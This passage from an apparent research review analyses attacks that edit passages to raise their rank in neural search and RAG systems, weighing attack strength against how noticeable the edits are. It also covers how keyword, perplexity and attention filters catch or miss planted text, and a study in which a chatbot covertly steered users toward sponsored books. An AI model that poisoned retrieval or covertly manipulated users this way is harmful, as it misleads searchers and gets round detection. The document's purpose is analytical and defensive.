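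Under a definition that handles all four cases, an edit made to raise a passage's rank is legitimate if it makes the passage more useful to a well-informed reader who asked the query, even if no search engine ever ranked it. The heading tells such a reader at once that the article covers the question, and the true answer saves another search. The echo adds nothing useful, and the false answer makes the passage worse. Near-synonyms chosen for their effect on the score also fail this test, even if readers don't notice them.

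This definition depends on the query, and a page can serve several queries. For example, a customer looking for honey gains nothing from advice on pruning and has slightly more to read. The definition also allows a small improvement to raise a page's rank a lot, as when the advertisement overtook the full guide. In that case the remedy is a better ranking model, and penalising the shop would be unfair.

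Researchers could test both matters directly. People who know the subject would see the original and edited passages, unlabeled and in random order, and say which would serve the searcher better. They would then compare the edited passage with a sample of those it overtook. A passage that rises from rank 60 to rank 8 has passed 52 others, and if the judges prefer most of the sampled ones, it ranks higher than it should.

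## The trade-off between going unnoticed and moving up the ranking

Papers on search attacks often mention a trade-off between going unnoticed and ranking highly. An attacker who must avoid suspicion has fewer edits to choose from than one who can make any edit, so their passage should not rank as high. This argument is sound, but it implies less about the published methods than one might expect.

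### What the argument establishes

Let S(e) be the strength of an edit e, and let N(e) be its naturalness, for example the share of readers who would call the edited passage normal. If the attacker accepts only edits with a naturalness of at least t, the greatest strength available is

S*(t) = max { S(e) : N(e) ≥ t }

Raising the naturalness threshold t can only remove edits from the set, so the highest rank an edit can reach will fall or stay the same. The best edit that meets the threshold therefore cannot outrank the best edit chosen without one.

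The highest rank an attacker can reach can be the same with or without concealment, because no passage can rise above first place. In the EMPRA paper's example about prenatal vitamins, Brittle-BERT's gibberish and EMPRA's fluent sentence both took the target passage to first place. EMPRA moved 95.6% of all passages from ranks 51–100 into the top ten, so an attacker who gave up concealment could add at most 4.4 percentage points. Among the lowest-ranked passages, EMPRA's share was 64.9%, which leaves room to add up to 35.1 points.

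The argument is also about the best possible edit, which real methods seldom find. They choose among a few hundred sentences or build a string one word at a time, and many rely on a stand-in model that only partly matches the real one. Their results are well below the theoretical maximum, so a new method can be both stronger and more natural than an old one.

Most methods also limit edits by a program's estimate of how natural the text is, rather than by readers' judgement. Tightening that limit can reduce how far a passage rises in the ranking without making the edit any harder for readers to notice.

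### PAT with and without its language requirements

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from versions of PAT that lack one or both of its language requirements. Liu and colleagues measured the strength of each version on the five lowest-ranked passages for each of 100 queries. The table shows these results alongside the readers' scores.

| Text added at the front | In the top 20 (%) | In the top 100 (%) | Average gain (places) | Imperceptibility score |
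|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 4.6 | 15.2 | 373 | 0.70 |
| PAT without the fluency requirement | 4.8 | 20.4 | 471 | 0.14 |
| PAT without the requirement to fit the passage | 11.0 | 29.4 | 569 | 0.14 |
| PAT without either requirement | 17.2 | 33.4 | 557 | 0.12 |
| The query itself (control) | 68.4 | 89.8 | 945 | 0.10 |

Removing both requirements raised the share of passages in the top 100 from 15.2% to 33.4% and lowered the imperceptibility score from 0.70 to 0.12. Against a second ranking model, the share rose from 21.6% to 40.0%, but no readers judged those edits.

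The paper contradicts itself about the cut-off. Its main results list 15.2% as the share in the top 100 and 10.2% as the share in the top 50, but a later passage about where to insert the string calls 15.2% the top-50 share. The table next to that passage also says top 100, so the wording is almost certainly a slip. (The same table seems to contain another one, since its figure for the control, 81.8%, is the control's top-50 share in the main results.)

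A more serious problem is in the paper's introduction, where Liu and colleagues write that their method raised nearly 98% of these passages and brought nearly 40% into the top 100. Only the weakened versions come close to that 40%. The full method never brought more than 25.8% into the top 100, even on the stand-in model that had guided it. The top-100 result claimed in the introduction and the imperceptibility score of 0.70 therefore come from different versions of PAT.

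An attacker presumably wants passages that rank high and look normal. If the two outcomes are independent, multiplying their shares gives a rough estimate of how often both happen. For the top 100, the estimate is 10.6% for PAT, 4.0% for the version without either requirement and 9.0% for the control. For the top 20, it is 3.2%, 2.1% and 6.8%. By this estimate, PAT does better with its requirements than without them. But the crude control does about as well as PAT for the top 100 and better for the top 20, because it is much more effective at moving passages up the ranking.

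The results also show that PAT's search falls short of the best edit. The version without either requirement could have chosen any string that the other versions chose, yet its average gain was smaller than that of the version that only had to be fluent. The fluent version also did better on the stand-in model, where it brought 41.2% of passages into the top 100, compared with 39.6% for the unrestricted version, so poor transfer to the real model cannot fully explain the gap. In the volcano example, the full method raised the war passage to rank 65, while the version that did not have to fit the passage produced "this type occurs two convolf" and reached only rank 123.

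The ablation is good evidence that PAT gives up some ranking gain to make its edits harder to notice. The size of this trade-off is less certain, because the readers saw no unedited passages and two rows of the published scores may contain an error.

### Smaller changes within one method

Chen and colleagues tested IDEM with two sizes of candidate pool. With up to 100 candidate sentences, it brought 77.9% of passages from ranks 51–100 into the top ten, with an imperceptibility score of 0.78. With up to 500, it brought 87.4% into the top ten, but the score fell to 0.64. For the lowest-ranked passages, the larger pool raised the share reaching the top ten from 41.4% to 54.3%. This gain was somewhat bigger, as one would expect where there is more room to rise.

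A larger pool should contain more natural sentences as well as more effective ones, so it need not make edits more noticeable. But IDEM uses a program to score how well a sentence fits, and if that program doesn't detect things that readers notice, a larger pool gives IDEM more chances to pick a sentence that ranks well but looks odd. Perplexity barely changed between the two settings, so it didn't reflect whatever the readers noticed. However, the readers' scores differ by only nine judgements out of 64, which could be chance.

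The obvious way to test this trade-off in PRADA is to vary how many words it may replace. PRADA keeps a replacement only if the rank improves, so a higher limit should make the attack stronger. It should also make the text more suspicious, because in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, suspicion rose with the share of words changed. None of the three reader tests that included PRADA compared different limits on the same passages. The nearest equivalent is the work by Morris and colleagues on TextFooler, where stricter limits preserved meaning better but made the attack succeed far less often.

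IDEM and EMPRA also have a setting that looks made for studying the trade-off. Both choose the edit with the highest value of

αC + (1 − α)R

where C is a program's score for how well the added text fits the passage, R is a ranking model's score for relevance, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. For a fixed set of candidates, a higher α can never lead to a choice with a higher R. To see why, write λ for α / (1 − α), so that the method maximises R + λC. Suppose edit 1 wins at λ₁ and edit 2 wins at a larger λ₂. Then

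R₁ + λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ + λ₁C₂ and R₂ + λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ + λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₂ − C₁) ≥ 0, so edit 2 fits at least as well as edit 1. The first inequality then shows that R₁ is at least as large as R₂.

The loss was small over most of the range. Bigdeli and colleagues report that EMPRA stayed about equally strong until α reached 0.95 and weakened only when coherence was the sole criterion. With IDEM, the share of passages reaching the top 10 began to fall earlier, at α = 0.5 for passages from ranks 51–100 and α = 0.1 for the lowest-ranked ones. The perplexity of IDEM's passages hardly changed until α was about 0.9. When coherence was the sole criterion, it averaged 31.8 for passages from ranks 51–100 and 43.6 for the lowest-ranked ones, lower than for the original passages in both groups.

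These results suggest that passages can be made more coherent with little loss in ranking, but this may simply be because a language model wrote all the candidates, so most are fluent before the weight has any effect. PAT's requirements, by contrast, influence the choice of each word. It is also unclear whether readers would notice any difference between the weights, because both papers used only automatic measures when varying α.

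Where text is inserted may also create a trade-off. Adding text at the start of a passage usually raises its rank most, but Liu and colleagues warn that an addition there may be easier to detect. To build CRAFT's training data, Bigdeli and colleagues tried inserting sentences at every position and kept the best result for each passage. Among passages from ranks 51–100, 72.9% reached the top ten when the best position was the start, 54.4% when it was after the first sentence, and 22.4% when it was after the fourth sentence or later. A classifier scored acceptability at 0.77 in all three groups.

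The paper presents this as a clear effect of position, but the groups contain different passages. A passage whose best position is near the end may be one that no added sentence helped much. The PAT experiments provide a fairer comparison because they used the same passages throughout. Without either language requirement, 33.4% of passages reached the top 100 when the string was at the front, 26.6% when it was in the middle and 24.0% when it was at the end. With the full method, the shares were 15.2%, 9.6% and 17.2%, so the end worked at least as well as the front. The requirements lowered the share by 18.2 points at the front and only 6.8 at the end. If additions at the end are also less noticeable, moving PAT's string there could have improved both its ranking results and its chance of going unnoticed, but no readers judged that version.

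In CRAFT's training data, 3,110 of the 5,000 edited passages from ranks 51–100 reached the top ten. Editing raised the average perplexity of these 3,110 by 4.3 points, from 37.6 to 41.9. The averages for the whole set imply a rise of about 6.4 points for the other 1,890, so the more successful edits were, if anything, slightly more fluent. This pattern could arise even if there were a trade-off within each passage, because a passage already close to the subject of the query may be easier both to promote and to extend naturally.

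### Seven methods on two scales

Bigdeli and colleagues present their results for EMPRA and six other methods as a trade-off between strength and naturalness. The table below shows the share of passages that each method moved into the top ten and the readers' imperceptibility scores. The weaker stand-in model was trained on a public collection of questions and answers, without access to the rankings of the model under attack. The control and GPT-4 use no stand-in model, so their figures do not depend on it.

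| Method | Ranks 51–100, best stand-in (%) | Ranks 996–1,000, best stand-in (%) | Ranks 51–100, weaker stand-in (%) | Imperceptibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPRA | 95.6 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 0.59 |
| IDEM | 87.4 | 54.3 | 65.3 | 0.63 |
| Query-prepending control | 86.9 | 47.8 | 86.9 | 0.50 |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3 | 61.5 | 43.4 | 0.47 |
| Edited by GPT-4 | 65.0 | 28.7 | 65.0 | 0.64 |
| PAT | 30.6 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
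| PRADA | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.42 |

The table gives no sign that stronger methods are easier to notice. PRADA is last in both strength and imperceptibility, and IDEM is second in both. The rank correlation between the first column and the last is about 0.4, so stronger methods tended to look slightly more normal. With the scores from the earlier IDEM test, including both of IDEM's settings, the correlation is about 0.1. There are too few methods for either correlation to be reliable.

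Every method in this comparison except EMPRA, IDEM and GPT-4 is beaten on both scales by another method. These three form something like a trade-off curve, from GPT-4 (65.0% for strength and 0.64 from readers) through IDEM to EMPRA (95.6% and 0.59). But the readers' scores correspond to 41, 40 and 38 "normal" judgements out of 64, which are too close to rank the three methods. The differences in strength are real, because they are based on thousands of passages.

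Even with larger samples, this comparison would not produce a trade-off curve, because each method appears at a single setting chosen by its developers. The methods also differ in the kind of edit, the amount of text added and the quality of the search. PRADA scores badly on both scales because swapping in near-synonyms is a poor way to promote a short passage and often damages the grammar. Its scores don't show how much further it could move passages up the ranking if its edits were allowed to look even less natural.

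A trade-off within each method can disappear when methods are compared. PAT became stronger but more noticeable without its requirements, and IDEM became stronger but apparently more noticeable with a larger pool. Yet in the IDEM test, both settings of IDEM were stronger and less noticeable than PAT. A reader who saw only one result for each method would conclude that strength and concealment go together.

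GPT-4 received one instruction and no information about the ranking, so its lower top-10 share may reflect a lack of optimisation rather than an effect of writing fluently. With the weaker stand-in model, IDEM's top-10 share falls to 65.3%, almost exactly GPT-4's figure. An attacker who cannot study the target system's rankings would therefore get almost no ranking advantage from using IDEM instead of GPT-4. It is unknown how readers would judge the two methods' edits in that situation, because the human test used only edits made with the best stand-in model.

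Changing the stand-in model can also shift the strength and naturalness of edits in the same direction. When Chen and colleagues trained one on only 200 queries, the share of passages from ranks 51–100 that Brittle-BERT moved into the top 10 fell from 81.3% to 33.2%, and Brittle-BERT's average perplexity rose from 107.9 to 131.3. The edits became both weaker and less fluent, which is possible only because the method was so far from the best available edit.

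### Why strength figures differ between papers

Comparing a strength figure from one paper with an imperceptibility score from another would be even riskier. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, PAT brought 10.2% of the lowest-ranked passages into the top 50. Chen and colleagues reported 20.1%, although they attacked the same ranking model and also used the five lowest-ranked passages per query.

The control, which always makes the same edit, had similar results in the two papers, with 81.8% and 78.3% of passages in the top 50 and average gains of 945 and 955 places. The passages were therefore about equally hard to promote, so the difference in PAT's results probably comes from how the researchers set it up. One likely reason is length, because PAT added six words in the first study and up to twelve in the second. Readers also found the longer additions more suspicious (0.55 compared with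 0.70), but different readers judged different passages in each study, so this is only a hint of a trade-off.

An attack's success also depends on the ranking model it targets. Chen and colleagues found that PRADA came closest to its originally published success rate when it attacked a poor ranking model, and they note that weaker models are easier to attack. A method can therefore appear more effective in one paper than in another even if the edited passages look the same to readers.

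The EMPRA paper reports the same strength figures as Chen and colleagues, apart from rounding, for PRADA, PAT, Brittle-BERT, IDEM and the control. It apparently reused the earlier edits or results, so it does not independently confirm them.

The CRAFT paper's figures are hard to compare with any of these because its test set contains a disproportionate share of difficult queries. The paper started with 1,000 queries and looked for inserted sentences that produced large gains. It found none for 125 queries, and included all of them in the test set with 75 of the others. Difficult queries therefore make up 62.5% of the test set, compared with 12.5% of the original sample. This should lower every method's results, including EMPRA's, so a lower figure for EMPRA there would not show that its 95.6% was wrong. The comparison between methods within that test may still be fair.

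### What a trade-off curve would require

To measure the trade-off, researchers would have to run one method at several strengths on the same passages. Readers would judge the results at every strength, along with the unedited passages, and no reader would see more than one version of the same passage. Researchers could then plot the top-10 share against the readers' sensitivity, d'.

At least four or five levels are needed to show the shape of the trade-off curve. PAT comes closest with four versions, but three of them scored between 0.12 and 0.14, and none scored between 0.14 and 0.70. IDEM has only two levels. The experiments that varied α covered many levels but didn't involve readers.

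The passages should include some from the bottom of the ranking. For passages from ranks 51–100, the best methods are already so close to 100% that a curve would look flat even if concealment made the edits less effective at raising rank. The study should also report how many passages both reached the top ten and went unsuspected. Multiplying the two averages, as in the estimate for PAT, gives the wrong number if the most effective edits also look the strangest.

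Recent work has not produced such a curve. The 2026 CRAFT paper assesses naturalness only with automatic measures. In 2025, Tonni and colleagues had readers compare two versions of TextFooler's edits, but TextFooler attacks classifiers rather than rankers, and two versions give only two points on the curve.

The shape of this trade-off matters to anyone who defends a search engine. If an attack's strength stays nearly constant until its edits are almost undetectable, then collapses, attackers can hide their edits with little loss of rank, and watchful readers will hardly slow them down. Attackers must accept lower ranks each time readers become more vigilant if strength instead falls steadily as edits become less noticeable.

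## Whether human notice matters when filters or language models read first

Alert readers can limit an attack only if they read the edited passage, and a program often processes it first. A spam filter may remove the passage, or a language model may use it to write an answer and show the user only that answer. Researchers disagree about whether an attack needs to escape human notice.

### Why fooling people might be necessary, and why not

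Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that human notice still matters when a filter reads first, at least for systems that interact with people. Fake news, spam, phishing and hate speech are ultimately aimed at human readers. An altered text may get past a classifier, but they expect its effect on people to be "negligible" if it no longer conveys its message or if it looks like a program wrote it. In their example, a few changed words got a fake news story past a detector that had recognised the original. The new version mentions a "Donald Hobo", which they think makes it useless as fake news.

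Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one that developed IDEM, take the opposite view in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that attackers need only get past a detection system and convey their meaning. Someone who posts an insult on a filtered website doesn't care whether readers can see the tampering, because the insult still works. In one of their examples, a rude sentence about a toaster is still rude after a crude disguise of the kind people really use, although the change is visible. PWWS, a published attack that replaces words with synonyms, changes "toaster" to "wassailer" and loses most of the insult.

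They therefore rank an attacker's goals, putting fooling the detector, preserving the meaning and needing few attempts ahead of making small changes and writing well.

To test this ranking, they collected ten datasets for tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech, and compared a simple rule-based method with five published attacks. Annotators rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 2. On toxic comments, the rule-based method averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35. The rule-based method got 72% and 64% of texts past the detector in the two toxic datasets, but only 1.1% and 6.5% in the two spam datasets, where none of the published attacks exceeded 2.2%. The experiments therefore support the argument much better for toxic comments than for spam, which has more in common with search attacks.

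Chen, Gao and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants when they read naturally. They rank naturalness below their other goals only when it conflicts with them. Tonni and colleagues add two cases in which readers clearly matter. A planted product review has to pass a filter and also convince shoppers that it is real, and a phishing email has to look plausible to people who have learned to watch for errors.

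Whether human notice matters depends on what the attacker wants from people, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The orchard shop wants customers to trust its offer, so visible tampering would cost it sales. A site that earns money from page loads only needs people to click. Someone who wants a false claim to appear in an AI answer needs a language model to accept the passage, and may not care how it looks to people.

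An attack can also do harm without convincing anybody, because it pushes better passages down. Suppose the empty sentence about people wondering when to prune lifts the advertisement from third place to first in the earlier list of three results, which had usefulness scores of 3, 2 and 0. The list's discounted cumulative gain falls by almost a third, from 4.26 to 2.89, even if every searcher immediately recognizes the advertisement for what it is. "Negligible" may be a fair description of the advertisement's influence on its readers, but it doesn't account for the drop in the quality of the ranking.

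### Reading, reading closely and acting on suspicion

An attack needs to fool people only if someone reads the edited passage, reads it closely enough to notice the edit, and then behaves differently because of it.

On an ordinary results page, people see a title and a short extract, and read the rest only after clicking. Anyone who becomes suspicious while reading the full page has already visited the site. Searchers are also less likely to read closely than the annotators in the tests, whose only task was to judge the passage.

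Suspicion doesn't always change what people do, either. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the second of which compared advertisements written by people with advertisements written by a language model, using 800 participants. The advertisements appealed to principles of persuasion such as authority and scarcity. When participants correctly recognised a machine-written advertisement, its appeal dropped by 21.2 percentage points, but 29.4% of participants chose machine-written advertisements despite knowing where they came from. Learning that somebody rigged a search result is more serious than learning that a program wrote an advertisement, so suspicion might weaken the effect of an edited passage more.

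A better argument for the importance of human notice is that a few alert readers can protect the rest. Suppose one reader in a hundred notices an edit and reports it. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of the first 300 will report it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A search engine that checks reports could then remove the passage. On a popular query, a passage with a near-perfect imperceptibility score of 0.99 might therefore last less than a day. This protection depends on people seeing the passage and on someone dealing with the reports.

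### Keyword filters

Automatic filters and human readers check for different things, so an edit can pass one and fail the other. For example, a reader can miss the look-alike Cyrillic letters that a filter catches.

Two of the papers on search attacks used spam detectors that react to heavy use of query words. Both detectors score each text and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold makes them stricter. Wu and colleagues tried seven thresholds on whole web documents, and Liu and colleagues tried four on 50 passages for each type of edit.

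| Type of text | Flagged at the most lenient threshold (%) | Flagged at the strictest threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated keywords (PRADA paper) | 81.0 | 99.4 |
| PRADA | 7.1 | 19.2 |
| Query-prepending control (PAT paper) | 28 | 98 |
| PAT | 4 | 86 |

PRADA largely evades this kind of filter at every threshold. This is expected, since it swaps words for near-synonyms, and "constitution monarchy" contains no more query words than "constitutional monarchy". PAT's advantage over the control depends heavily on the threshold. At the second most lenient threshold, the detector flagged 14% of PAT's passages and 80% of the control's, but at the strictest it flagged most of both.

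Neither paper reports how often its detector flagged unedited text, so the figures have the same weakness as an imperceptibility score without a false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter setting may produce more false alarms. In a large collection, even a low rate would remove many genuine passages. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO would remove 88,000.

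At one of its stricter settings, Wu and colleagues' detector flagged 98.2% of the documents with repeated keywords and 15.6% of PRADA's. Their three labellers suspected these two types in 94% and 15% of their judgements. The rates are probably close by coincidence, because the threshold is arbitrary and a program that counts query words would not be expected to react to a phrase like "he awards". This evidence does not justify treating the detector as a substitute for readers.

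### Perplexity filters

Some filters instead reject text with unusually high perplexity. The perplexities of PAT's additions overlap with those of genuine passages, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a strict threshold rejects too many genuine passages and a loose one misses too many edits.

Recent studies have measured this problem. Most concern retrieval-augmented generation, and the adversarial text is usually a passage that an attacker has added to the collection, not an edited version of an existing page. Their results therefore apply only partly to search attacks.

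*ADMIT* (2025), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checking, mixed 100 planted passages with 900 clean ones for each of its datasets. A perplexity filter flagged over 60% of the clean passages and missed more than 80% of the planted ones. At those rates, fewer than 4% of the flagged passages would be planted, compared with 10% if passages were flagged at random. A second filter scored how much each passage's wording differed from that of the other search results, but the scores did not differ significantly between planted and clean text.

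Studies of filters often summarise performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For a perplexity filter, this is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The filter in *ADMIT* scored 0.23, so the clean passage usually had the higher perplexity.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested another attack on three collections, each with 236 to 275 adversarial passages and nearly 500 clean ones. The AUC was 0.548 on general questions and 0.760 on questions that require information from several documents. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the corresponding d' values are 0.2 and 1.0. On the second collection, the AUC shows that a typical adversarial passage had higher perplexity than a typical clean one, but the averages were almost equal, at 13.1 for adversarial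 passages and 13.3 for clean ones. Presumably a few clean passages with very high perplexity raised the clean average.

On the third collection, which contains financial texts, the AUC was only 0.197. The adversarial passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 compared with 20.1. A filter could reject text that is too fluent, but according to the study, it would then penalise the most reliable genuine passages. On the collection with an AUC of 0.760, the same rule would tend to reject genuine passages rather than adversarial ones. A search engine that covers many subjects would therefore need a separate setting for each subject to determine whether it rejects the most fluent or the least fluent text.

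*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested its attack and an older one against the same defences. A perplexity threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of the new attack's passages, and more elaborate detectors caught up to 34.2%. These defences caught 67–94% of the older attack's passages. A perplexity threshold of 50, with GPT-2 as the scoring model, would also have rejected many of the genuine low-ranked passages in the IDEM experiments.

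Crude text can also pass such a filter. The simple method that Chen, Gao and colleagues tested damaged grammar more than the other attacks did, yet a language model rated its texts as more fluent. They suspect that the damaged text resembled the large amount of informal writing, such as Twitter posts, in the model's training data.

### More specific filters

A short insertion has little effect on the average perplexity of a longer text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that instead divides each passage into two parts and compares their perplexities. It flags a passage if the difference exceeds a cut-off, which the operator sets in advance using a sample of clean texts. If 5% of the sample exceeds the cut-off, the filter should wrongly flag about 5% of new clean texts, as long as they resemble the sample. In principle this method suits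 inserted sentences, which can make one part of a passage less predictable than the other. It should do less well against a complete rewrite, where both parts have the same style, and it could wrongly flag genuine pages that mix headings with ordinary prose.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) looks for signs of influence rather than bad writing. Its filter uses the answering model's attention, roughly the weight the model gives to different parts of its input. Among attacks that had succeeded without the filter, it removed the planted passage in 86% of cases on average. That figure does not count any genuine passages it also removed. The approach is promising because a planted passage has to influence the answer to do harm, and this influence can leave traces in the model that no human reader could check for, even when the passage reads well.

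### When the user reads only an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation removes the reader's first assumed task altogether, because an edited passage can shape the answer without the user ever seeing it.

The language model can also hide signs of tampering. Suppose a passage contains the clumsy, false statement "apple trees best time prune is when full blossom". A person who saw it in search results might well become suspicious. An AI answer could rephrase it as "The best time to prune apple trees is when they are in full blossom", which is still false but reads smoothly. The human tests of PRADA, PAT, IDEM and EMPRA all measured reactions to the passage itself, so their results cannot be used to predict whether people would notice anything wrong with such an answer.

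Someone who grows apples will probably still object to the claim, even if the sentence reads well. The user's protection therefore depends less on the edit's wording than on its content and the user's knowledge of the subject.

This also changes which edits are worth worrying about. Adding "Many people wonder when to prune apple trees" may lift the orchard shop's page into the passages the model receives, but the sentence contains no information about pruning for the model to use in its answer. The shop gains little unless the answer mentions or links to it. The false statement about blossom can still have an effect through the model's answer, even if nobody visits the page.

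Many systems show links to their sources, so some users could still find the edited passage, but only those who open the source can notice anything odd in the passage's wording. Suppose that 5% of users open it and are as alert as the annotators in the IDEM test, who suspected PRADA's passages in 55% of their judgements. Fewer than 3% of all users would then suspect the passage. Making the edit half as noticeable would lower that share by only about 1.4 percentage points, so the attacker would have little reason to give up ranking strength for more natural wording.

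A few alert readers offer proportionally less protection when fewer users open the source. If only 5% of users open it and one in a hundred of those reports it, a 95% chance of at least one report requires about 6,000 users, compared with 300 if everyone opened it. Users may also open a source because the answer surprised them. In that case, they would check implausible claims much more often than plausible ones, and a subtle falsehood would be the least likely to lead anyone back to the edited page.

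### Whether people notice a steered answer

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book, some through a traditional search page and others by chatting with a language model. Some of the books were sponsored, and the search page ranked these higher. One version of the chatbot showed the sponsored books first in a row of suggestions but kept their original, neutral descriptions. Another version tried to persuade participants to choose them.

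The study measured influence and awareness separately. It recorded whether participants selected a sponsored book, whether they then kept their chosen book or took one dollar instead, and whether they detected any bias. The cash offer is a useful check because a person who picked the promoted book only to end the conversation would probably take the dollar.

Few participants noticed that the chatbot was steering them. The detection rate was 17.9% when the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books and 9.5% when it also concealed its intent.

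These percentages are hit rates, so interpreting them requires knowing how often people would suspect a neutral conversation. If one person in twenty would, d' is about 0.7 for the first result and 0.3 for the second. If one in ten would, these values fall to about 0.4 and 0, which would mean people could not tell the concealed version from honest advice.

The comparison with search attacks is limited because the chatbot had the whole conversation in which to persuade, while an edited passage supplies only part of the material for an answer. An edited passage should have less influence, but it may be harder to notice, since a single altered claim does not make the whole conversation sound like a sales pitch. The search page and the chatbot that only placed sponsored books first are in some ways closer to a ranking attack. They changed the books' positions but not their descriptions, so reading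 the descriptions carefully could not have revealed the change.

The study also included an open version, in which the chatbot promoted books after a warning and with a "Sponsored" label. A shop or search company can label products it has agreed to promote, but not a passage that somebody has edited without its knowledge. For those passages, users depend on the company's filters and their own judgment of whether the answer is true.
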